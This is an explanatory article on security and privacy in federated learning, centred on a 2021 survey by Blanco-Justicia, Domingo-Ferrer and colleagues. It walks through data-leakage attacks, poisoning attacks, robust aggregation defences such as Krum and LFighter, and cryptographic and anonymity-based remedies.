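# Josep Domingo-Ferrer on security and privacy in federated learning

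## Federated learning and what its updates reveal, 2017 to 2020

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phones that hold what people type or hospitals that hold patient records. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into an improved shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They expected a gain in privacy because the raw data never leave the device, and what the client sends can never contain more information than the data and "will generally contain much less". Over the next four years, other researchers showed that what the client sends can still contain a good deal of information about its data.

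### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the model's current parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each chosen client then computes a gradient on its own records. The gradient gives, for every parameter, how fast the model's error would rise if that parameter rose, so the client moves the parameters a small step the other way. It may take one such step or many. It then sends the server its update, meaning the change it has made to the parameters, and the server averages the updates, with more weight for clients that have more data. If w is the current model, nₖ the number of records that client k holds, n the total over the participating clients and δₖ client k's update, the new model is

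w′ = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) δₖ

Federated Averaging combines clients' updates by weighting each one by the client's share of the records. Suppose the model has a single parameter, now at 2.0. Client A trains on 100 records and moves it to 2.4, an update of +0.4. Client B trains on 300 records and moves it to 1.8, an update of −0.2. The server computes 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × (−0.2) = −0.05, so the new shared value is 1.95. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) found that Federated Averaging was still the most widely used way of combining updates.

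An update here always means the new parameters minus the old, because the formulas in the central survey on this subject mix two conventions. The survey's part on security defines an update as the old parameters minus the new, but the server still adds it to the old model. In the example, that would move the parameter in the wrong direction, to 2.05. The part on privacy uses new minus old. The error does not affect the arguments.

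### The survey and its question

That survey, *Achieving security and privacy in federated learning systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2021), has six authors. They posted a nearly identical version on the preprint server arXiv in December 2020, and *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in September 2021. Josep Domingo-Ferrer is a computer scientist at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, where he holds the UNESCO Chair in Data Privacy. The first author, Alberto Blanco-Justicia, works in the same group, as do Sergio Martínez and David Sánchez. Adrian Flanagan and Kuan Eeik Tan were at Huawei in Finland, and Huawei helped fund the work, alongside the European Commission and the Catalan and Spanish governments. According to the paper's statement of roles, Sánchez and the two Huawei authors conceived the work, and Domingo-Ferrer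 supervised and edited it.

In their survey, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues ask whether a federated system can protect both the clients' data and the shared model. The clients want to keep their records private from the server and from each other, and the server's operator wants to stop malicious clients from corrupting the model. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues wrote that earlier surveys had treated these two problems separately. Four years later, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues made the same complaint and counted only one of 16 surveys that attempted both, although their own table lists several as covering attacks and defences for each problem.

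### Who can attack

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues distinguish four adversaries in privacy attacks. A curious server follows the protocol but studies every update. A malicious server also tampers with training by deciding which version of the model each client sees. A curious client follows the protocol and watches how the shared model changes from round to round. A malicious client also sends updates crafted to extract other clients' data, and it can use crafted updates to poison the model as well.

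A client can learn something about the others by subtraction. In the example above, client A sees the shared parameter move by −0.05. If A knows that its own weighted contribution was 0.25 × 0.4 = +0.10, it can work out that the other clients contributed −0.15. This reveals B's update completely if B is the only other client. With a thousand clients, the remainder combines 999 updates, and A cannot tell which client produced any feature of it.

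Unless a cryptographic protocol hides the individual updates, the server receives each one separately and can tell which client sent it. The server also sets up the model. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues add that it may know its clients by name, for instance when their telephone company owns it, so that whatever it infers is linked to a real person.

### Words and input features

The simplest leak occurs in models that process text. Such a model begins with an embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. Each gradient step uses a batch of records and changes only the rows for words in that batch. Every other row has a gradient of zero, so the non-zero rows show which words the client used. McMahan and colleagues had warned of a leak of this kind in a footnote.

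In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) used the word list for membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Their attacker checks whether any batch's list contains every word in the record. This test detects every record that was present, but it also produces false positives, which become more common as batches grow and the lists lengthen. On Yelp reviews of health services, 92% of its positive results were correct with 32 reviews per batch and 62% with 512.

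Updates to other layers can reveal the record itself. For example, a client might train a single linear unit, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, on one record (x₁, x₂), where b is the bias. If g is the rate at which the error changes with z, then by the chain rule the gradient is g·x₁ for the first weight, g·x₂ for the second and g for the bias. A server that finds weight gradients of (0.6, 1.0) and a bias gradient of 0.2 can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to recover the client's record, (3, 5). The server does not need to know the size of the client's step. A step of 0.1 produces an update of (−0.06, −0.10) for the weights and −0.02 for the bias, and the ratios are the same.

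Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Inverting Gradients*. If a network has a fully connected layer (one where every output depends on every input) with a bias, and only fully connected layers come before it, the gradients uniquely determine a single input. This holds as long as some error signal reaches each of those layers, because recovering the input requires dividing by a gradient that isn't zero.

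The division does not recover individual records from larger batches. Suppose the client also trains on a second record, (1, 1), for which g is 0.6. The averaged weight gradients are now (0.6, 0.8) and the averaged bias gradient is 0.4, so the server computes (1.5, 2.0). This is the average of the two records, weighted by their error signals, and it matches neither.

Depth also hinders the attacker, though less dependably. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns. Division at the first fully connected layer then yields that layer's input, a set of processed features from which the attacker still has to recover the pixels. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes how to do this by carrying the gradients back through the convolutional layers one at a time and reconstructing the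 input of each. A malicious server has an easier route. As Geiping and colleagues point out, it can put a fully connected layer at the front of the network, or set the convolutional layers so that the image passes through them unchanged.

### Properties of the data

An attacker who cannot recover a record may still learn a property of the records. In the passive form of property inference that Melis and colleagues devised, the attacker needs auxiliary data, some with the property of interest and some without. In each round, the attacker uses the current shared model to compute the updates that both kinds of data would produce. The attacker trains a classifier on these labelled updates to tell the two kinds apart, then applies it to the updates observed from other participants.

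The property can be irrelevant to the model's task. Melis and colleagues trained a model with two parties to tell men from women in photographs. Their classifier perfectly separated the other party's batches of photographs of Black people from the batches without any, although race and gender were almost uncorrelated in the data (correlation −0.005). Their explanation is that the lower layers of a network learn to separate inputs by many kinds of features, whether or not the task requires them.

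In the active form of the attack, the attacker adds a second output to its local copy of the model and trains the copy to recognise the property as well as perform the main task. Its updates push the shared model to represent data with and without the property differently, which makes it easier to tell from other clients' gradients whether their data has the property.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues repeat this account but define the attack slightly differently, as inferring properties of a class. In their example, each class in a face-recognition model is one person, and the attacker learns that a person wears glasses. Melis and colleagues had deliberately excluded that case, because a model that recognises Bob must contain some information about his appearance, and they doubt that a good classifier could or should hide it. They count as a leak a fact about some of the training data that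 the model does not need for its task, such as Alice's presence in the photographs Bob used to train a gender classifier.

Their results weaken as more clients join. On face photographs, the attack remained fairly accurate with 12 participants and then declined. They tested no more than 30 participants, whereas some deployments have millions. When clients averaged whole models, as in ordinary federated learning, the attack detected two of the faces they tried and failed to detect two others.

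### Imitating a client's data

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator that turns random numbers into fake samples and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real data. They are trained against each other until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, noticed that a client in federated learning can use the shared model it receives each round as the discriminator, because that model has learned from the victim's data to recognize the victim's class. The attacker trains a generator against the shared model until the model classifies its output as that class. Hitaj and colleagues compare this to a police artist who draws a suspect he has never seen by correcting the sketch as a witness comments.

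The attacker can also label its fake pictures of Alice as pictures of somebody else and train on them. The victim's device, which has the real pictures, then has to adjust the model more to tell Alice apart, so its updates carry more distinctive detail about her.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues give three limits of this client-side attack: it requires changing the architecture of the shared model, the attacker's influence can become insignificant after many iterations, and the output imitates the training data without reproducing the victim's actual samples. The list comes from *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* by Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), who instead attribute the second limit to the server's averaging, which dilutes each client's contribution. Their explanation seems better because it applies from the first round.

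Melis and colleagues are harsher about the third limit. They argue that the imitations resemble the training data only when all members of a class look alike, as handwritten nines or photographs of one person do. When they ran such an attack on a gender classifier, they got a generic female face, from which nobody could tell whether a particular woman's photograph had been in the data.

Wang and colleagues moved the attack to the server to escape these limits. Their discriminator classifies samples, distinguishes real ones from generated ones and identifies which client each came from. The server can train it to identify clients because it holds every client's individual update, and this lets the server steer the generator towards one victim's data. In the passive version, the server does not alter the training, so clients see no sign of the attack. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the attack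 on handwritten digits and a set of face photographs, where members of a class look alike, so Melis and colleagues' objection also applies to these demonstrations.

### Rebuilding the record itself

Gradient inversion aims at the training data themselves. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from a random dummy input and a random label, run them through the shared model and compute the gradient they produce. They then adjust the dummy data, leaving the model alone, so as to minimise

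‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

where ∇W′ is the dummy gradient and ∇W the one the client sent. As the gradients converge, the dummy input turns into the client's record. Zhu and colleagues recovered images almost pixel for pixel, and sentences with only a few wrong words. The method worked only for batches of up to eight and images of up to 64 × 64 pixels, on networks with random weights that they had modified to make the optimisation smooth. A larger batch means more unknowns to solve for. It also means more equivalent answers, since N records can appear in N! orders with the same averaged gradient, and the optimiser struggles to choose between them.

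Geiping and colleagues removed several of these restrictions within a year. They matched the direction of the gradients and ignored their size, which shrinks as a model learns. This let them recover recognisable photographs from a trained network 152 layers deep. They found that extra depth, which protects against simple division, weakened their optimisation attack very little. Averaging gradients over a batch gave better protection. From the averaged gradient of 100 images, they could recover only a few recognisable ones. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) still put the limit at batches of 100.

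Neither version of the survey covers any of this. The journal received the manuscript in May 2020, eleven months after Zhu and colleagues' paper, and a revision that November, but the published reference list includes neither that paper nor the work of Geiping and colleagues. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues use "reconstruction attacks" to mean drawing samples from the distribution of the training data, as a GAN does. By leaving out the other work, they understate what a server could learn. They say it could obtain prototypes of a client's data, but a server that saw one client's update from a small batch could already, in the right conditions, recover the actual records.

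## Poisoning attacks and the survey's tests of defences

The server cannot check its clients' data because it cannot see them. A client can relabel its records, or send an update that it did not compute from any records, and the server can judge only the update itself. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues classify these attacks by their aim. In a Byzantine attack, a malicious client tries to stop the shared model from converging. In a poisoning attack, the client wants the model to converge and work well except for an error the attacker has chosen, such as recommending one particular video to every viewer.

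The word "Byzantine" comes from a classic problem about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may send false messages. It covers accidents as well as malice, because a software bug, a transmission error or a client with honest but unusual data can produce an update that looks as wrong as a malicious one. Later papers often classify attacks differently. In the slides of a 2025 talk, *Privacy and Security in Machine Learning*, Domingo-Ferrer counts Byzantine attacks as untargeted poisoning, and label flipping and backdoors as targeted poisoning. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training records. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also embeds a pattern in the records so that the model learns to react to it.

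### Why a plain average is fragile

Suppose three clients each send one number and the server averages them. If two clients send 1, the third can make the average 5 by sending 13, because (1 + 1 + 13) / 3 = 5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that if the server combines updates by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single client that knows the other updates can set the result to any value.

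A real client does not usually know the other clients' updates, but Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that it can estimate their sum late in training, when updates change little between rounds. They add that the damage lasts only a few rounds. An attacker who wants a lasting effect must outweigh the honest clients repeatedly, either by scaling up its own update, which they call boosting, or by working with other malicious clients, some of which may be fake accounts. Attackers can also make their updates look ordinary, so a defence that only catches obvious outliers may miss them.

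### The defences

All the defences in the survey require the server to read individual updates. In the most direct one, the server compares the model's accuracy on test data with and without a client's update, and discards the update if it lowers accuracy. This requires a labelled test set, which the server may not have, and a separate evaluation for every client in every round.

Distance filtering needs no test data. The server computes the average update and discards any that lie unusually far from it. A large coalition can defeat this by shifting the average. The coordinate-wise median is harder to shift, because the server takes the middle value for each parameter and ignores how extreme the outer values are. With a trimmed mean, the server sorts the values for each parameter, drops a fixed share from both ends and averages the rest.

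Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, selects one client's whole update. The server first assumes that at most f of the n updates are malicious. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, and it keeps the update with the lowest total. With updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10 and one assumed attacker, each score uses two neighbours:

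| Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 (1.3 is equally near) | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 75.69 + 79.21 = 154.90 |

Krum picks 1.0. The median is 1.1, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end gives 1.13. The plain average is 2.86, more than twice any of these.

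Krum requires the server to compare every pair of updates, so the work grows with the square of the number of clients. It also discards every update but one, including all the other honest ones. Multi-Krum, a variant by the same researchers, discards fewer by selecting several updates and averaging them.

### What the survey tested

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues ran all their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They tested every defence described above except the trimmed mean, and they report most of the results only as graphs.

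They began with ten clients, all of which took part in each of 20 rounds. Without an attack, the model reached 98.54% accuracy, close to the 98.89% of the same network trained in one place. They then had one client try to make the model classify 4s as 7s, multiplying its update by factors from 2 to 12. Smaller factors had some effect, but the attack became significant only when the factor was at least ten, the number of clients. This is expected, because the server averages the updates, dividing each by ten. They call this attack a backdoor, but in Domingo-Ferrer's later terms it is closer to label flipping, because it affects a whole class of digits and needs no special pattern.

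Attacks are easier when the same ten clients take part in every round. The next experiment used 1,000 clients and sampled either 1% or 10% of them in each of 100 rounds. The single attacker scaled up its update by the number of participants, but the attack had very little success, and only for a few rounds after the server selected the attacker. At 1% sampling, a given client takes part in one round out of 100 on average, so most of this protection comes from how rarely the attacker is selected. All four tested defences reduced the attack's success further, to nearly zero once the model was past its inaccurate early rounds.

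Coalitions were much more dangerous. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues kept the 1% sampling and gave between 10% and 40% of the clients the same malicious goal. They also lowered the boosting factor to 2, which made each attacker harder to detect. Without a defence, the attack succeeded with coalitions of 10% or more. A 10% coalition has at least one member among the ten sampled clients in about 65% of rounds, so the model has little time to recover.

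Against a coalition of 20%, distance filtering did worst and the other three defences worked well. At 40%, distance filtering and the median both failed. Accuracy checking and Krum still worked, with very similar results, but Krum needed much less computation and no test data. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues therefore singled out Krum as particularly interesting. They also warned that a lone attacker might do more harm in other tasks, such as those with many more than ten labels.

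### Krum beyond its guarantee

The theorem behind Krum does not explain its success against a 40% coalition. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum withstands f attackers only if the server receives more than 2f + 2 updates. Each round of these experiments had 10 clients, so the theorem allows at most three attackers per round. A 40% coalition supplies four on average and, by a simple binomial estimate, more than three in about 62% of rounds. A 20% coalition supplies more than three in about 12% of rounds.

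*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) later raised the limit with a small change to Multi-Krum that lets it tolerate any number of attackers below half, the most any such rule can tolerate. With ten updates, that means four attackers instead of three. A 40% coalition would still supply five or more of the ten updates in about 37% of rounds. In about 17% of rounds, the attackers would outnumber the honest clients, and a rule that selects from the tightest group of updates could easily pick an attacker's.

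The original theorem has another condition, which is probably harder to meet. Honest updates must all be random estimates of the same true gradient and lie close to it. For ten updates and three attackers, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than about 11% of the gradient's length. An update from a client that trains on few records will often be farther away than that. The condition also gets harder to meet during training, because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best settings while the differences between clients remain.

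The good result at 40% comes from one task, and parts of the set-up may have helped. The server moved the model only a quarter of the way towards each round's result, which reduces the effect of a bad round. The researchers also divided a single data set of digits evenly among the clients, so honest clients had similar data.

Krum does much worse when clients' data differ. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared aggregation methods on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 clients whose data differed. The plain average reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and Krum only 46.9%. The gap between Krum and Multi-Krum suggests that the problem lies in relying on a single client, whose update reflects only its own unusual data. Using Krum here would reduce accuracy more than many attacks would.

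*Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that Krum can fail even when the number of attackers is within its limit, if the attackers know what the honest clients are sending. This is a strong assumption, but Blanchard and colleagues made the same one when they stated their guarantee for Krum. The two results are compatible because the proof of failure applies where honest updates vary too much for the guarantee to hold.

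### How many attackers to expect

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, doubt that coalitions this large occur in practice. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million Android devices to control 25% of its clients. They think an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of clients, or directly manipulate the updates of up to 0.01%. They studied only untargeted attacks, which aim to lower a model's overall accuracy.

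At those levels, even plain averaging still worked. On CIFAR10, poisoned data reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and manipulated updates to 82.9%. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is "highly robust" in practice even without a special defence. That conclusion seems too strong given one of their own results. On a set of handwritten characters, manipulated updates from one client in ten thousand cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, a loss that most operators would want to prevent.

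Their case for defences that need little computation is stronger. With norm bounding, the server shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed length and then averages as usual. This limits the effect of boosting, though it cannot detect an attacker. With this or another robust rule in place, attacks by 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was also effective against poisoned data.

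In a consortium of hospitals or banks, by contrast, a handful of attackers is a sizeable share of the few dozen members, and every member may take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect in systems of this kind, even with plain averaging. They also think manipulated updates are unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software, but their experiments do not test this.

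### LFighter

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) returned to coalitions in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, which proposes a defence against label flipping. They began with the problem that this attack barely changes the update as a whole. They had one client train a model with 11 million parameters on CIFAR10, first with the original labels and then with its cats relabelled as dogs. The two updates had almost the same length, and the angle between them was 0.41 degrees. For the parameters that feed the "cat" and "dog" outputs alone, the angle was 115 degrees.

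The reason is in the gradient. For each possible class, the error signal at the output is p − y, where p is the probability the model gives to the class and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the image is a 7 and the model gives 0.7 to "7" and 0.2 to "1". An honest client's error signals are 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 for "7" and +0.2 for "1". An attacker who has relabelled the image as a 1 gets +0.7 for "7" and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for "1". The signs are reversed for these two classes, and the signals for the other eight are identical. In a large model, the many parameters unrelated to the attack mask this difference.

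The server therefore examines only the last layer. It finds the two classes with the largest gradients across all clients and sorts the clients into two groups by the similarity of their parameters for those classes. Attackers who share a goal send similar gradients, so the server marks the smaller or more tightly packed group as suspect and averages the updates of the other group. The server does not need to know how many attackers there are, but it needs some idea of how the classes are spread among clients, because it uses a different grouping method when each client holds only one class. The method also assumes that attackers make up no more than half of the clients who hold the targeted class. When each client holds only one class, it instead assumes that there are fewer attackers than honest clients who hold the class the attackers want the model to output.

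The journal *Neural Networks* published the work in 2024 as *LFighter*. In the 2022 version, Jebreel and colleagues tested the defence with up to 50% attackers. They again present their main results as graphs, but they give figures for stability, measured as the standard deviation of accuracy on the targeted class during training, divided by the mean accuracy. Lower values are better. On CIFAR10, with similar data across clients and 40% attackers, LFighter scored 0.14, close to the plain average's 0.13 with no attack. Under attack, the plain average scored 0.26, the median 0.31 and Multi-Krum 1.25.

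Their tests also weaken the survey's case for Krum by showing that MNIST, the survey's only data set, is a poor guide to how well these methods work on other data. On MNIST, when clients held similar data, almost every method withstood up to 40% attackers, and the plain average also did well. Jebreel and colleagues attribute this to how little the digits vary. On film reviews, the attackers relabelled positive reviews as negative. With eight attackers among 20 clients (40%), which is within the 2f + 2 limit, the model trained with Multi-Krum misclassified every positive test review in every round.

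### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Another group has since tested LFighter. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, compared it with older methods and their own, using 40% attackers who each flipped several labels. The figures are percentages of test images that the final model classified correctly:

| Method | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, dissimilar data | CIFAR10, similar data | CIFAR10, dissimilar data |
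| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 51.85 | 53.99 | 47.21 | 50.95 |
| Median | 96.10 | 95.67 | 63.90 | 60.93 |
| Multi-Krum | 97.45 | 96.74 | 32.86 | 44.08 |
| LFighter | 97.45 | 96.76 | 69.96 | 64.58 |
| AntiFLipper | 97.06 | 96.77 | 70.09 | 68.23 |

LFighter performs well, even though it was built for a narrower attack than the one tested. Multi-Krum matches it on MNIST but does worse than plain averaging on CIFAR10. Sampling may partly explain the CIFAR10 result. In the test with similar data, 20 of 100 clients took part in each round, so the number of attackers would have exceeded Multi-Krum's limit of eight in roughly 40% of rounds.

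AntiFLipper is much faster than LFighter. On CIFAR10, when clients had similar data, it took 48 milliseconds per aggregation, compared with 468 for LFighter. It is faster because each client measures the shared model's accuracy on its own data and reports the result to the server. Clients with flipped labels get low scores, and the server gradually excludes them. The defence depends on malicious clients reporting honestly, and the attackers in the experiment only flipped labels.

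Other researchers have not found a rule that works against every attacker. *GuardFed* (2025) describes how defences that look for outliers become less effective when clients' data differ and attackers adapt, because an honest client can then look as unusual as a malicious one. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that attacks tailored to robust aggregation still seriously reduced accuracy in systems where clients add noise to their updates for privacy. Many newer defences therefore return to the idea behind accuracy checking and give the server some clean data of its own.

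FLTrust is one of these. The server computes an update on its clean data, gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction, and rescales them all to the length of its own update. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested it in *Federated Art Chase* with ten clients adapting the last layer of a pretrained model to recognise sketches. When the server simply averaged the updates, a backdoor planted by 30% of the clients worked on 21.9% of the images carrying the pattern, and one planted by 50% worked on 31.3%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.8 points, so an operator who watched only that figure could easily have missed the attack. FLTrust reduced the two success rates to 1.8% and 4.0% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

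The clean data were 1,000 sketches left over from the model's earlier central training. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues had objected to accuracy checking because a server may have no test data. That objection is weaker when the operator has already trained the model on its own data, but it still applies when only the clients have suitable records, as may happen with a group of hospitals.

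## Why privacy defences obstruct security defences, and two proposed remedies

The survey's poisoning defences and a curious server's privacy attacks both require access to individual updates. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues based their central argument on this overlap. If the server receives only the total of many clients' updates, it cannot look for poisoned ones. If clients add random noise to their updates instead, the server can still inspect each one, but the researchers judged that enough noise to protect anyone would make the model unacceptably inaccurate. They concluded that clients need a form of privacy that leaves individual updates visible and exact.

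### How a total hides a bad update

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined updates. Google researchers published the best-known version in 2017. As *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) explains, it relies on random masks that pairs of clients share and that cancel in the sum. One client of each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Take again the two honest clients with updates of 1 and the attacker with 13:

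| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | +20, +7 | 28 |
| B | 1 | −20, +4 | −15 |
| C (attacker) | 13 | −7, −4 | 2 |

The server adds 28, −15 and 2 to get 15, the correct total. The median of the real updates is 1, but the server cannot work that out from the total, because updates of 4, 5 and 6 would also have added up to 15. The number the attacker sent also looks harmless. Real protocols do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so a masked value on its own reveals nothing about the update.

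Blanco-Justicia and colleagues acknowledge that this method does not reduce accuracy. Besides its conflict with security, they object that it adds a lot of communication and requires clients to reach each other, which is difficult for phones that are often offline.

### Comparing updates that stay hidden

The survey concludes that cryptographic aggregation makes it "impossible" to detect malicious clients. That is true if the server learns only the sum of the clients' updates. But cryptographic protocols can compute more than sums, including the distances between updates, which are all that a defence like Krum needs.

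Through secret sharing, a server can learn the squared distance between two clients' updates without learning either update. Each client hides its update as the value of a polynomial at zero and gives several other clients the polynomial's value at different points. Suppose one client hides its update of 5 as 5 + 3x, so the clients at points 1, 2 and 3 receive 8, 11 and 14. A second client hides its update of 2 as 2 + x, so the same three clients receive 3, 4 and 5. Each of the three subtracts one share from the other and squares the result, which gives 25, 49 and 81. From these results, the server finds the only quadratic that fits, 9 + 12x + 4x². Its value at zero is 9, which is the squared distance (5 − 2)².

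BREA, a protocol that So, Güler and Avestimehr published in 2020, compares updates in this way. The server uses the distances to choose which updates to keep, and the clients sum their shares of only those updates. So the survey's claim was already too strong when the journal published it in 2021.

The drawback is that every client must send a share as large as its whole update to every other client. *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) estimates how long this would take at average mobile speeds. With 100,000 clients and a small network of about 22,000 parameters, one round would take 21,948 seconds, or about six hours, compared with 0.16 seconds for ordinary federated learning. The paper argues for a competing system, and its estimate assumes that all 100,000 clients take part in the same round. If the server sampled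 only 100 clients, the same formula would give about 22 seconds for the small network and about three hours for one with 15 million parameters.

### Costs in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems are much faster, especially those that check each hidden update against a fixed limit instead of comparing updates with each other. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), every client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its hidden update is within a set length and reveals nothing else about it. The system needs only one server and three rounds of messages per aggregation, whereas the best earlier system of this kind needed 9 to 13 rounds with 1,000 clients. Clients do about 1.6 times as much computation as in that system. The additional proofs take 0.49 seconds for about 1,000 parameters and 7.0 seconds for about 16,000, the largest size tested, and *Armadillo* is not intended for very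 large models. As with norm bounding, an attacker who flips labels but sends an update of ordinary length will pass the check.

More thorough checks are also possible. *SLVR* (2025) measures the accuracy of updates without revealing them to the server, because clients first split them into secret shares. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) runs Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust on updates protected by homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers but is slow at comparing them. To avoid slow comparisons, the system multiplies all the updates by the same secret number and decrypts only the differences or other intermediate results. If the secret number is 7 and two differences are 2 and 3, the servers see 14 and 21 and can still tell which is larger.

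With two servers and a model of 100,000 parameters, they measured this much communication, in gigabytes:

| Clients | Length limit | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

Krum needs the most computation because it makes pairwise comparisons, while the computation for FLTrust grows only in proportion to the number of clients. On CIFAR10, accuracy was about 90% without an attack and fell very little when 40% of clients were attackers.

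Kasyap and colleagues say that updates stay private as long as one server is honest. Their version of the trimmed mean also seems to require that no server runs two clients of its own. All the decrypted differences contain the same secret factor, so a server with two clients could compare the known difference between their values with the decrypted one, find the factor and then work out other clients' values. A second, independent server is also hard to arrange in practice. Ma and colleagues argue that a company can rarely isolate its own servers from each other, and that outside servers add engineering work and operational risk.

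### Hiding the author of an update

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues proposed showing the server every exact update but hiding who sent it. They reasoned that data without names or other identifying content become sensitive mainly when someone can link many facts to one person. The server cannot do this if updates are unlinkable, meaning that it cannot tell which client produced an update or whether two updates came from the same client. The survey limits the idea to data without identifying content such as pictures or names, which excludes face recognition and probably phone keyboards, because people type names.

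Even if a client's name is removed from the message, its network address and the time of sending can identify it. The client could use an anonymity service such as Tor, but would then have to trust its operators. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues preferred to have clients pass each update to one another until one of them submits it to the server. They left open how to design the forwarding protocol, how to give clients a reason to forward other clients' updates, and how to reward good updates and punish bad ones without revealing who produced them.

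### The co-utility protocol

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021) addresses all three tasks. Its protocol is intended to be co-utile, meaning that self-interested participants follow it because everyone benefits and no one gains by deviating.

A client encrypts its update together with a random number so that only the server can read them. It also applies a hash function three times in a row to the same message and attaches the result. A hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The client signs the package and sends it to another client, which drops it if the sender's reputation is too low. Otherwise, the second client forwards the package with probability p or submits it to the server with probability 1 − p. Each forwarder replaces the previous signature with its own.

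If p is 0.5, the first forwarder submits the package with probability 50%, the second with probability 25% and the third with probability 12.5%. On average, a package passes through two forwarders. The author never submits its own update. If it did, the server's best guess would always be that the submitter was the author.

The server discards some packages unread, depending on the submitter's reputation. In the experiments, it dropped half of the packages from clients with a reputation of zero and none from clients at 0.5 or above. It decrypts the rest, looks for outliers in each batch and adds the good updates to the model.

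For each good update, the server publishes the triple hash. The author can then prove authorship by revealing earlier hashes in the chain. It sends the double hash to the first forwarder and gets a signed receipt. It then shows the single hash and the receipt to its accountability managers, which are other clients that the protocol assigns at random to keep its reputation score. The author and the first forwarder each receive half of the reward, and later forwarders get nothing. If all forwarders shared the reward, each would submit the package immediately to avoid splitting it further, and the only forwarder would know that the client who sent it the package was the author. Forwarders still have a reason to help because none of them knows whether it is the first.

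Punishment works backwards along the chain. The submitter's accountability managers ask the submitter to show a signed package from a previous client. If it can, they pass the request to that client's managers, and so on back to the author, which has no such package and loses reputation. The server does not learn where the chain ended. Newcomers start with zero reputation, so a client gains nothing by rejoining under a new name to escape a bad reputation.

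Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues tested the protocol with 100 clients over 500 rounds. In the more realistic test, 90 clients always sent good updates and ten sent bad ones 80% of the time. The correlation between a client's reputation and its share of good updates was 0.998. Of 50,000 updates, about 4,000 were bad. The server discarded 2,831 updates because of the sender's reputation. Once reputations had settled, about 80% of the discarded updates were bad. One client that turned malicious in round 100 did not fall to a bad client's typical reputation until about round 260.

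These experiments show that the reputation scores work, but they do not measure any model's accuracy. The guarantee that clients will send good updates also depends on whether the server can recognise bad ones. The protocol allows any detection method, but the experiments used distance from the average, which would miss many label-flipping attacks.

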